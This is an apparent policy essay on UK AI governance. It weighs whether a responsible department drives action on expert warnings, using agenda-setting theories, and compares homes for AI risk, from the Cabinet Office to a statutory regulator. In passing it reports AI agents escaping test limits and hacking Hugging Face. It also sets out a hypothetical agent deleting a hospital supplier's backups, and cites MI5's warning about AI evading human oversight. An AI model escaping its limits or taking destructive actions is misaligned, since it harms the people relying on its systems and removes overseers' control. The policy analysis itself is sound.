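| **A department was responsible when the warning came** | Consistent with all three claims, though the department may not have been the cause | Counts against the claim that a department is sufficient |
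| **No department was responsible when the warning came** | Counts against the claim that a department is necessary | Consistent with all three claims, though the government might have ignored the warning anyway |

Testing the third claim requires comparing the rows. Suppose, for illustration, that six out of ten warnings with a responsible department led to action, and three out of ten without one. A department would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for action, but the government would have acted twice as often where one existed. Testing whether it also acted faster would require a separate comparison of the time between warning and action.

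The bottom right-hand box, for dangers that nobody was responsible for and nobody acted on, is the hardest to fill because these cases may have left no minister's statement, departmental file or committee report. Historians are more likely to know of an unassigned warning if it eventually succeeded or if the disaster happened. A list of famous cases will therefore tend to make unassigned warnings look more successful than they were, and so understate the case for making a department responsible.

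### Does the department cause the action?

Even a large difference between the rows might mislead, because departments usually become responsible for a danger when someone in government already cares about it. That concern could then lead both to a department being made responsible and to the action. This is likely because the Cabinet Office usually chooses lead departments by existing policy and expertise.

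The eruption of an Icelandic volcano was a large part of the reason the UK got both a responsible department and a plan for volcanic eruptions. The National Risk Registers of 2008 and March 2010 did not mention volcanoes. Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". In April 2010, ash from Eyjafjallajökull closed some 300 airports in 12 countries. The government put the transport department and the Foreign Office in charge of its response. It later added eruptions to the register, and by 2023 the transport department led on preparing for them. The presence of a responsible department alongside a plan therefore doesn't show that the department produced the plan.

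Advocates of ownership can accept all this and still argue that the department matters. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues compared public concern after Covid-19 to an immune response that fades, and urged the government to build lasting protections before that happened. A department may only be given responsibility for a risk because of political attention, but officials with a budget can keep working after ministers have lost interest. If that is right, the department's effect should be clearest several years after a scare, when the risks assigned to a department still have staff and plans and the rest have been forgotten.

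The order of events is also useful evidence. If officials were already spending money on a danger before anyone made their department responsible for it, the new responsibility cannot have started the work. Cases in which a danger gained or lost a responsible department for unrelated reasons, such as a new prime minister merging two departments to save money, are better evidence. If work on the danger then sped up or stalled, with no new scare to explain it, gaining or losing the department was probably the cause. Such cases are rare. A prime minister who creates a technology department is probably already interested in technology, so any increase in activity might come from that interest.

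This objection mainly weakens the claim that having a responsible department makes action likelier and faster, because that claim depends on comparing groups of cases. It does not refute the claim that a responsible department is necessary, because even if political attention prompts the first response to a warning, further action might still require a department.

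## The case that political attention comes first and the department follows

Ministers can give serious attention to only a few subjects at a time. Political scientists call the process that selects those subjects agenda-setting, and departments play a small part in their main theories of it. In these theories, a warning succeeds when it interests politicians, who then find or create a department to do the work. When no department is responsible for a danger, usually no senior politician cares about it yet.

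A British prime minister who worries about a danger can make a department responsible for it within a week. Andy Burnham abolished one department and gave AI strategy to another within days of taking office. It is harder to explain why a prime minister would start to worry.

### Kingdon's streams and windows

The best-known explanation comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in Washington for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979 and added 23 case studies.

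Kingdon concluded that three largely independent "streams" of activity run through government at the same time. In the problem stream, officials notice conditions and come to believe that they should do something about some of them. They may notice a condition because a figure they monitor gets worse, a disaster happens, or an existing programme goes badly. In the policy stream, specialists propose solutions, criticise and combine one another's ideas, and drop the ones that look unworkable or too expensive. In the politics stream, elections, new appointments, pressure groups and changes in the national mood alter what politicians want to do.

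Big changes happen when the streams join, during what Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or a new government can open one. Someone then has to attach a solution to the problem and persuade politicians to adopt it. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, because they put their time, reputation and sometimes money into a proposal that may come to nothing. They often spend years giving speeches and writing papers before a window opens. Windows close quickly, so an entrepreneur who starts on a proposal only after a disaster will probably be too late.

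None of this requires a department to be responsible already. An expert worried about an unassigned danger needs a workable proposal, some allies and a lot of patience. Kingdon's interviews also suggest that officials rarely decide what politicians care about. People described the president, his staff and his appointees as important in 94% of the interviews, but career civil servants had far less influence on the agenda. They mattered more in narrowing down the solutions and carrying them out. Academics and researchers also had more effect on the choice of solutions than on the agenda. (The 94% measures who insiders thought was important, which may differ from who actually was.)

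However, a danger without a department starts at a disadvantage in the problem stream. If nobody in government collects figures on it, ministers have to learn of it from a disaster or from the work of outsiders. Dangers that have not yet caused a disaster often have no official figures either. The AI Risk Unit that Toby Ord proposed for BEIS might have tracked progress in AI research, which would have given officials something to monitor.

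Kingdon's evidence is also limited because the subjects he studied, health and transport, already had federal departments and congressional committees. His interviews can't show how a subject without them would have fared. American campaigners also have more places to seek support. If the White House ignores them, they can approach dozens of congressional committees with real power over bills, whereas in Britain the government controls most of Parliament's time.

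Kingdon found that competition between congressional committees for control of a subject sometimes caused stalemate and sometimes sped up action. King argued in *Turf wars* that the boundaries between committees are always shifting because committees keep fighting over who gets which bills. If British departments behave similarly, each will leave an unassigned danger to the others until it becomes a popular issue, and then several will claim it. Departmental responsibility would then follow political attention, even if no prime minister planned it.

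The choice of department may also depend on how politicians see the problem. In a recent restatement of Kingdon's framework, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a way to explain policy under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI fits that description well, since a minister who sees it as an industrial opportunity will think of the business department, and one who sees it as a threat to national security will think of the Home Office or the Cabinet Office. Politicians therefore have to make some progress on what kind of problem AI is before they can make progress on which department should be responsible for it.

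Critics said Kingdon made policy look almost random. He answered that each stream has its own regular patterns and that budgets, procedures and the national mood limit what can happen. A more serious difficulty is that once a policy has changed, a historian can nearly always find a window to explain it. To test the theory on a past warning, a historian has to identify the event or election that should have opened the window without looking at what the government did next.

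### Baumgartner and Jones on sudden change

Policy on many subjects stays much the same for decades and then changes completely within a few years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain this pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

In their account, a small group of officials, politicians and interest groups controls a subject most of the time, and everyone else accepts the group's description of it. Critics break this control by changing how the public sees the subject or by taking it to an institution that the group does not control, and they often do both at once. Each new participant attracts others, so attention grows and policy can change very fast.

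Nuclear power was one of their main examples. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee promoted it, and most people associated it with progress and cheap electricity. Critics then took their worries about safety to the courts, state regulators and other committees in Congress. Public discussion turned to accidents and waste, and by the end of the 1970s American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors.

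If Baumgartner and Jones are right, policy on a danger that no department handles might change faster, once politicians take notice, than policy on an established subject. A department that already handles a danger has reasons to resist a new warning about it. The warning may imply that the department has failed, cost it money or annoy an industry it works with every day. No department has an interest in blocking action on an unassigned danger, although there is also none to argue for it.

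This advantage is smaller than it looks if a department is responsible for the technology but not for its dangers. Before 2023, for example, nobody was clearly responsible for catastrophic AI risk, but BEIS and DCMS both had policies to support the AI industry. Officials who want to protect such policies can resist a warning without accepting that the danger is their job.

The reorganisation of July 2026, which moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to a new institution, is a test of whether such moves cause change. If they do, AI policy should look very different within a few years. Even then, the interest in AI that led Burnham to make the move might explain the change better than the move itself.

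### When ministers turn to experts

Warnings about new technology usually come from specialists, and a separate body of research looks at when governments listen to them. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a collection of studies on the subject, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. Its members must share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

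Haas argues that decision-makers who face a problem they don't understand turn to experts, whose interpretation of the problem shapes what the decision-makers think their interests are. If the experts then gain positions inside government, their influence can become permanent. It often takes a crisis to start this process, because officials don't always realise how little they know. Sometimes the experts' own findings are the shock, as when a scientific report gets into the news.

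On this account, experts would probably have unusual influence on policy towards a danger that no department handles. Officials have no established view of it and no in-house specialists, so they depend on outsiders for the basic facts. Outsiders might even find it easier to persuade officials about an unassigned danger than about a familiar one, where the department has its own experts and opinions.

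Haas's collection covers five expert networks and two similar groups, in fields including nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer. It compares policymakers' beliefs and actions over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. This is better evidence than a success story alone, because it gives some idea of what happens without the experts. But Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases cannot show how often such networks fail.

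Haas himself reported that earlier studies of American policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and temporary. He also reported that when evidence was ambiguous and experts split into camps, governments tended to settle the matter on political grounds. This is a problem for warnings about loss of control, because AI researchers disagree about how likely it is and may not form a single epistemic community.

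The contributors also differed on why leaders listen to advice. Some assumed that leaders in a crisis look for credible technical advice and defer to it, while others assumed that leaders accept only advice that helps them do what they already wanted or win new allies. The British government's sudden interest in AI safety in 2023 could fit either view. If the second is right, an expert does better to look for a minister whose plans the warning would serve than to keep improving the evidence.

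Expert networks also need help from other people. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) matches kinds of actor to Kingdon's streams and places epistemic communities mainly in the problem stream. This suggests that experts can establish that a danger is real, but someone else may have to design the policy and win the political argument.

### Subjects that never come up

Some warnings are never debated. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz criticised political scientists for studying power only where people openly made decisions. They argued that a group can also exercise power by maintaining values and procedures that keep a subject out of public discussion.

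*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines "nondecision-making" as what happens when prevailing values, accepted rules, power relations or the means of force stop a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. For example, a researcher might never send a minister a warning because everyone knows that no department deals with such things. If the minister had read the warning and rejected it, that would have been a decision.

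Their example came from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small American town. The town's school administrators had serious complaints but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like them. Nobody had rejected the complaints, and the record of the town's decisions would not have shown that they existed.

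Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers can study an event that did not happen, because they can still observe the neglected issue and the rules and values that hold it back. This approach is useful for studying failed British warnings that left few government records. The published papers of the people who gave the warnings survive, and so do the procedures that might have kept the warnings out. Those procedures include a national risk assessment that looks two to five years ahead and select committees that each examine one department.

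Of the four theories, this one gives the most support to people who want a responsible department, since rules that leave a subject between departments can keep it off the political agenda. But a department can also keep a subject off the agenda by assuring everyone that the danger is being dealt with, which gives other ministers less reason to ask about it.

*Nondecisions and Power*, a 1975 critique of Bachrach and Baratz, objected that they had failed to distinguish subjects that someone covertly keeps off the agenda from subjects that a general bias keeps off. The two problems need different remedies. If nobody opposes action on a danger and it fits no department, assigning it to one may be enough. But if a powerful company or minister wants the subject left alone, a new department will face the same opponent. The omission of AI from the 2023 list of lead departments looks more like an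 administrative gap than the result of such opposition.

The four theories would lead one to expect different things from the history of expert warnings.

| Theory | A warning that no department handles should succeed when | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | A crisis or new government arrives while someone has a proposal ready | The government acts at a quiet time, on an idea that nobody had promoted |
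| Baumgartner and Jones | Critics change the public's view of the subject or take it to a new institution | Policy changes a little each year inside the same institution |
| Haas | Officials are uncertain, the experts agree and a shock makes officials ask for advice | Officials ignore united experts after a shock |
| Bachrach and Baratz | Someone changes or gets round the rules and assumptions that kept the subject out | The warning succeeds through normal channels, with the rules unchanged |

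### What British governments have paid attention to

All four theories began with American cases or international negotiations. The largest body of British evidence comes from the UK Policy Agendas Project, which has measured what governments pay attention to over many decades. Jennings, Bevan and John (2010) describe how its researchers adapted an American coding system to sort the contents of British government speeches, Acts of Parliament, budgets, news coverage and opinion polls by topic. The main speech is the Speech from the Throne, which the government writes and the monarch reads at the start of each parliamentary session. By counting how much of each speech concerns crime, for example, researchers can follow the government's interest in crime from year to year.

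The project's main book, *Policy Agendas in British Politics* (John, Bertelli and colleagues, 2013), covers half a century of policy-making. It traces how topics such as the economy, international affairs and crime became more or less important to government, and compares the government's priorities with those of the media and the public. It treats Thatcherism and New Labour as key points of change.

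Two members of the project separately analysed the speeches from 1940 to 2005 and found the uneven pattern that Baumgartner and Jones had described, with long quiet periods and sudden jumps. Attention also became more fragmented over time, and their tests showed turning points in 1964 and 1991. Both came soon after a change of prime minister, which fits Kingdon's emphasis on new governments, but other changes of prime minister were not followed by one.

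*Representation, Agendas and Institutions* (Bevan and Jennings, 2012) compared speeches, laws and budgets in Britain and the United States between 1951 and 2003 with polls that asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Governments responded to the public most in their speeches, and less where there was more "friction", which the 2014 version of the study defines as the organisational and cognitive costs of making a change. A minister can change a speech quickly, but a law has to pass both Houses and a budget needs the Treasury's agreement.

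Peter John, writing about the project on an LSE blog, reported that governments tend to legislate on the topics they emphasise in their speeches. This link grew stronger over time under Conservative governments and weaker under Labour and other governments. A promise in a speech is therefore some evidence that a law will follow, but how strong that evidence is depends on which party is in power.

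These findings support the view that attention comes in bursts and that politics drives it. They are much less useful for judging whether a responsible department matters, because the researchers sorted their material by topic and did not separate dangers that had a department from dangers that had none. The topics are also too broad to pick out a single warning about AI, since the coding system puts space, science, technology and communications under one heading.

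The data also end before the Office for AI existed. The Comparative Agendas Project, which publishes them, lists British series on public spending from 1910 to 2007 and on public opinion from 1946 to 2015. The Bevan and Jennings study is a poor guide to how governments respond to expert warnings, because it covers problems that many voters already name. An expert who warns about a new technology is usually trying to interest ministers in something that few voters have heard of.

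### Attention, decision and delivery

The friction result points to a confusion in the argument about departments. People who say that "nothing happened" after a warning may mean that ministers ignored it, discussed it without reaching a decision, or made a decision that nobody carried out.

Attention means ministers or senior officials spend time on a danger, for example by asking for briefings, mentioning it in speeches and answering questions about it. A decision commits the government to something specific, such as a budget, a new body or a law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as the point when a government selects an idea over its competitors and formally makes it policy. Delivery comes afterwards, when people spend the money and enforce the law, and keep doing so after news coverage stops.

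Kingdon similarly separated the subjects that officials take seriously from the much shorter list of those close to a decision. A later edition of his book used President Clinton's 1993 health reform to show the difference. People agreed there was a problem and the politics looked favourable, but specialists had not settled on a proposal. Health care became one of the most prominent subjects in Washington but still had trouble getting to a decision.

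British AI policy has examples of attention, decision and delivery. Labour promised binding rules for AI developers but had produced no bill by the end of 2025, which is attention without a decision. Setting up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 was a decision, and the institute's testing of new models since then is delivery.

The claim that nothing happens until a department is responsible is weakest for political attention, because ministers can pay attention to any issue. A decision needs someone with authority, but the prime minister has that authority and can choose a department on the same day. The claim is strongest for delivery, because somebody has to employ the staff and an accounting officer has to be responsible for the public money.

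It therefore helps to record, for each past warning, when ministers first took the danger seriously, when they committed money or powers, and whether the work was still going several years later. If ministers set up a programme without a responsible department and cancelled it two years later, that would refute the claim that a decision requires such a department, but it would also be good evidence that delivery does.

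### The reply that windows close

People who want a responsible department can accept that attention usually comes first. Their best reply is that attention may fade before the work is finished, while a department's staff and budget can remain. In Kingdon's own account, policy windows close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, because they try to get action and fail, or because the event that alarmed them fades from memory. Writing a law, passing it and recruiting people to enforce it can take years. Few scares last that long, and the minister who took up the cause may have moved to another job before the work is half done.

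A department can also help before the window opens. Kingdon's entrepreneurs succeed because they have a proposal ready, but an outsider can seldom prepare everything a government needs. Civil servants know which powers ministers already have, what a scheme would cost and which colleagues will object to it. If nobody in government has worked this out before a crisis, ministers may spend the whole window finding out what their options are.

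This reply is persuasive about delivery but only partly so about preparation, because outsiders can prepare more than it suggests. Kingdon's account of Ronald Reagan's 1981 budget describes proposals that think tanks had developed for years before the election made their adoption possible. A standing department may also fail to use a policy window, as DSIT arguably did with Labour's promise of binding rules.

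A smaller permanent body may do much of what advocates expect from a department. The AI Security Institute began during a burst of political interest and outlasted the prime minister who created it and the department it belonged to. But a minister has always been responsible for it, so its survival doesn't show how long a similar team would last without one.

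## Where AI risk should sit: the case for each home

People who agree that AI risk needs a permanent home disagree about where in government it should be. Some would choose a technology or business department, and others the Cabinet Office or the security agencies. Some would leave AI to existing regulators, coordinated by a small central team, and others want Parliament to create a new body that ministers don't run.

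### A technology or business department

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called Burnham's decision to abolish DSIT a mistake. She argued that AI is an "expansive and ill-defined policy area", and that DSIT could consider it together with other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital services.

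This is a good argument for anyone worried about AI risk. To judge how much damage a new AI agent could do, an official has to find out what the underlying model can do, which public services use the agent and how the networks it runs on might fail. The people who knew these things worked in DSIT's AI Security Institute, Government Digital Service and telecoms teams, all under one secretary of state. Since July 2026 they have been split between two departments, and the AI minister has a post in only one of them.

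A business department could make a similar claim. BIST took over DSIT's science work, and the UK government expects it to support firms from basic research to expansion. Its officials may therefore meet a developer years before its products reach a hospital or a bank. But the government justified breaking up DSIT by saying that technology and innovation underpin all industry, culture and public services, rather than being separate sectors. If so, any department for technology will spend much of its time on subjects that belong to other departments.

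The main difficulty is authority. Dunlop accepts that DSIT at first struggled to exert influence across government. She thinks Burnham should have given it the backing it needed. That might well have worked, but DSIT's influence would then have depended on the prime minister's interest, as the Cabinet Office's does. Critics also suspect that a department that promotes an industry will be slow to restrain it.

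The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) shows the limits of Narayan's authority in February 2026, when he was still a DSIT minister. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him whether every regulator had looked for gaps in its rules on AI. He could not speak for regulators outside his department. Another minister was responsible for the use of AI in public services, and Narayan did not know what powers the Government Digital Service had to enforce its standards on other departments. He had expert colleagues and a clear brief, but AI was being used well beyond that brief, so his inability to answer did not reflect incompetence.

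### The Cabinet Office and the prime minister

Burnham chose the Cabinet Office, though his initial reasons had little to do with AI risk. In July 2026, the government said that the new AI Taskforce would pursue growth, prosperity and public sector transformation, and that getting the civil service to use AI was urgent. It moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office as part of the same "step change".

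By 30 November he was making the case on grounds of safety. He told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Attackers had just hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and he believed they had used AI tools. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he ordered an investigation, asked DWP for an expert-led review and asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid check of every department's cyber defences.

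The last of these orders is the best argument for the Cabinet Office. A technology secretary could have asked other departments to check their defences, but those departments could have put their own priorities first. That is harder when the Cabinet Secretary is asking on the prime minister's behalf. The Covid-19 Inquiry's view that the centre of government should lead in the largest emergencies also supports this case.

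A prime minister also has more access to people outside the country, which matters because most of the companies that build the most advanced models are foreign. In the days before the hearing, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. A junior minister could not do either as easily.

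However, this authority lasts only as long as the prime minister's interest. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports his admission that he "had to be persuaded" to have an AI minister in Cabinet. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. He became much more interested after the attack on DWP and a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter might have had less effect if it had been less dramatic or had arrived in a quieter week.

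Dunlop also objects that the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise other departments' technology while it was part of the Cabinet Office, so being close to the prime minister does not guarantee that departments do as the centre asks. Her example is about getting departments to adopt technology, which takes years of cooperation. Ordering a security check in an emergency is easier, and the Cabinet Office is probably better at it.

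### The security agencies and their departments

In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, said the domestic security service had to think about AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library reproduced this passage for a debate the following January. McCallum called himself on the whole a tech optimist and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. But he thought that even if AI might never "mean" harm, it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He thought people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking deeply about this already, and he assured them that this work was under way.

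McCallum named a civilian institute as one of the bodies that should be working on the problem. He was not asking for responsibility for AI to move to MI5 or to the Home Office, whose secretary of state answers for MI5. In January 2026 a Labour peer quoted his speech in the Lords while urging the government to negotiate safety controls with other countries, according to Westminster Brief.

The case for making the security agencies responsible for AI risk rests on what they already do. They can keep a company's secrets, which makes it easier for the company to report an embarrassing failure early. They may also learn about a dangerous system in a country whose government and developers would never disclose it voluntarily. And they have staff who handle technical emergencies. When a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, led to 32 government services going offline in autumn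 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre worked to contain the damage with OpenAI, whose technology had found the problem (LBC, *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*).

Government bodies other than the intelligence agencies also do such work. The Government Cyber Unit, for example, ran two pilot programmes that used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, Narayan told MPs in October (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

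This home is a difficult fit because security agencies mostly look for enemies. There is no hostile state behind an agent that wrecks a company's records during a routine task, or a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, noted an apparent shift in the government's focus from safety to narrower security concerns, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Narayan had told the same committee in February that the AI Safety Institute's change of name reflected the growing importance of AI to national security.

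There is also no single security minister to take on AI risk. The home secretary is responsible for MI5, the foreign secretary for GCHQ and its cyber security centre, and the defence secretary for the armed forces. Toby Ord's scheme reflected this division by giving the Ministry of Defence only autonomous weapons and the protection of nuclear command. Much of what the agencies learn is secret, so an outside expert who warned them might never find out what they thought of the warning.

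### Existing regulators with a central function

The March 2023 white paper started from the idea that AI is a tool whose dangers are best judged by those who already regulate the places where people use it. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told peers that what is permissible in a police force might not be in a marketing firm. Using existing regulators also let the government start at once, without waiting for a law or creating new bodies that might overlap with them.

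Under the white paper's plan, a regulator that knows its own sector well may miss a danger that is developing in another or that cuts across all of them, a weakness the plan's designers recognised. The Bishop of Leeds raised this in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said regulators had told the committee that they could cope with whatever was coming, but also that they had no idea what was coming.

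The central function was the government's answer to this problem. Officials built its risk team before its other parts. The team's job was to scan for emerging dangers, pass information between regulators and advise them on improving their skills. An official, Lizzie Greenhalgh, told the committee that the team considered all AI risks, including those that come from how widely people adopt AI and how vulnerable society is to its failures. The AI Safety Institute had a narrower job, concentrating on the most advanced models. The government had also promised to publish a register of AI risks around March 2024, about a year after the white paper.

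By November 2023 the committee was struggling to find out how large the function was. Baroness Harding compared it with the institute, which had a £400 million commitment, and asked for the risk function's budget and staff numbers. Greenhalgh praised the team, which included economists, lawyers and AI forecasters, but did not know the budget and offered to write. The committee's report on large language models the following February (House of Lords, 2024) included a section headed "Where are the central functions?"

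The risk team was DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, and the department had an AI risk register by February 2026. But that month Onwurah asked Narayan, the AI minister, for the analysis of regulatory gaps that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023, and he said he had not seen a single assessment covering the whole of AI. In July the government abolished DSIT without saying publicly where the function or its register would go.

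Support for the regulators themselves continued after the white paper. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sectoral approach right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Labour government kept that approach and promised to add a law for the developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told the human rights committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation".

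The approach leaves gaps, though. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. Yet in July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that large parts of the economy had no regulator clearly overseeing AI. Its examples, which Computer Weekly also reported, included recruitment and some of the work of central government.

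More seriously for AI risk, existing regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, said three regulators had told it they had no power to stop a new AI product. She compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests before release, combined with enforcement afterwards, were an appropriate place to start. That approach is much less reasonable for a system that nobody can switch off than for a biased recruitment tool, where a court can compensate the applicant later.

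### A statutory body outside ministers' control

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single, independent AI regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said the UK was unprepared for the consequences of AI, "however potentially dire they may be". The committee objected in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law places most of the responsibility on whoever uses an AI system and little on whoever designed it.

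The committee proposed much greater powers over AI than any British body has now. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the new regulator would test systems, approve high-risk ones before use, stop unacceptable ones from going on sale and order companies to withdraw those already in use. It would also write binding codes of practice, punish companies that broke them and order remedies for individuals without making them pay prohibitive costs. The committee wanted the law to ban some uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems that might escape human control.

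The committee also wanted legislation to give the AI Security Institute a legal basis and to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it. Two statutory bodies would then test AI systems, so the bill would have to divide the work between them.

Other organisations have proposed different versions of this home, and they disagree about whether the AI Security Institute should become the regulator.

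- ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligent AI, proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator with powers of enforcement. It would have put the regulator under DSIT, which still existed then.
- In the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the think tank wanted the AI Security Institute to be independent and at arm's length from government, but without regulatory powers, so that it could concentrate on the science of testing.
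- Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* set out a statutory National AI Centre that would bring existing regulators together and fill the gaps between them, which is close to the white paper's central function with legal powers added.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, who introduced his own AI bill in the Lords in 2023, cared more about the breadth of the law than about the institute. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) rejected "wait and see" and asked for a bill based on general principles that would apply to every sector. In August 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to require testing before release and to let regulators intervene when a model poses a serious risk.

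Supporters of a statutory body must first persuade the government to legislate, and have not done so. In February 2026 Narayan told the human rights committee that the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he saw no reason to reform it. The government missed its deadline for replying to the committee's September report and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

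By then the institute's access looked less secure, because ministers had needed weeks of talks to keep it. Voluntary access can disappear, which may be a reason to pass a law. But a British law would not oblige an American company to sell its models in Britain, and one that disliked the terms might choose not to, so an independent regulator would still need ministers to do the diplomacy.

### If an AI agent disabled a hospital supplier

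Suppose a company runs blood tests for six English hospitals and uses an AI agent to maintain its computers. During a routine update, the agent locks the staff out and deletes the backups. The hospitals postpone operations, doctors treat patients without test results, and several patients come to serious harm. Nobody attacked the company. Banks, councils and other hospitals use the same agent.

Something like this is plausible. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the hack in September, asking what companies had to report after such incidents and whether the rules were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

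Some things would be the same wherever AI risk sat. The supplier and the hospitals would know before anyone in government. Because the health service had stopped working, the health department would lead on keeping patients safe, and its secretary of state would answer to Parliament for their care. The NHS would pay for the extra treatment. The five homes would differ mainly in how they dealt with the agent.

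| Home for AI risk | Who in government learns first | Who decides whether others must stop using the agent | Who pays for the investigation | Who answers in Parliament for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology or business department | The health department, which then tells the technology or business department | The developer, at the secretary of state's request | The technology or business department | Its secretary of state |
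| Cabinet Office | The health department, which alerts the Cabinet Office | The prime minister for government departments; the developer for private users | The Cabinet Office, or a department it asks to investigate | A Cabinet Office minister, and the prime minister at question time |
| Security side | The National Cyber Security Centre, if the supplier suspects an attack | Each user, after a warning from the centre | The agencies involved | The foreign secretary for the centre; the home secretary for MI5 or the police |
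| Existing regulators | Whichever regulator the supplier or hospital already reports to | Each regulator, where it has the power | Each regulator | The minister responsible for each regulator |
| Statutory body | The statutory body, if the law requires a report to it | The statutory body, by ordering the developer to withdraw the agent | The statutory body, from public money or a charge on developers | The minister who oversees it; its head would also face select committees |

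The first column of answers depends more on reporting rules than on the choice of home. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies that provide essential services or manage other firms' computers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The supplier in the example has not suffered an attack, so its lawyers might argue that it has nothing to report. If Parliament extends the bill to loss of control and near misses, as ministers were considering in October 2026, any of the five homes could learn of the incident within a day. Without that extension, the government might find out from a hospital manager or a newspaper.

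The most urgent decision is whether the other users should switch the agent off. A technology secretary could ask the developer to disable it. A prime minister could ask more forcefully and tell government departments to stop using it, but could not order a bank to do so. The National Cyber Security Centre could quickly warn thousands of organisations and leave them to decide. Financial and health regulators might have powers over the firms in their own sectors, but they would act separately. Only the statutory body in the human rights committee's plan could order the developer to withdraw the agent everywhere in Britain. Parliament could give that power to a secretary of state instead, so the need for it supports legislation more than it supports an independent body.

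Compensation would be harder for the patients to get. They could sue for negligence, and the supplier could sue the developer if its contract allowed. But as Mondaq notes, developers can exclude liability in their contracts, and strict liability for defective products applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. The supplier's insurer or the NHS might therefore pay for the developer's mistake. Four of the five homes would not change this, but the human rights committee's regulator could order a remedy without a long court case.

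MPs could question several ministers about the agent, but might struggle to find one who could answer everything. In September 2026, before the Commons had settled into the new arrangement, two committee chairs wrote to Narayan about AI. Onwurah addressed him at both of his departments. He replied to the other chair, Liam Byrne of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, from the Cabinet Office, and said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A statutory regulator would give MPs an expert to question as well as a minister, but the two might blame each other.

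### What the disagreement is about

The Cabinet Office can combine its authority with a technology department's expertise if the experts move there. The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, moved there as a whole in July 2026, but the people around them, such as the digital service and telecoms teams, did not. If the institute's staff can still reach those people quickly, the Cabinet Office has most of DSIT's expertise and more power to act on it. If they can't, Dunlop is right that something was lost in the move.

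Independence from ministers and access to them are harder to combine. The institute's letter reached Burnham in November 2026 because the institute was part of his government, and within days he read it out to MPs. But the public saw the full letter because he asked the institute to publish it. An institute outside ministers' control could have published a warning he found inconvenient, though he might also have found that warning easier to ignore. An institute independent of ministers could still depend on the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic are to put up to £200 million into a British biosecurity lab, with £100 million from the government. A regulator that relied on the companies' money would need strong protection from them.

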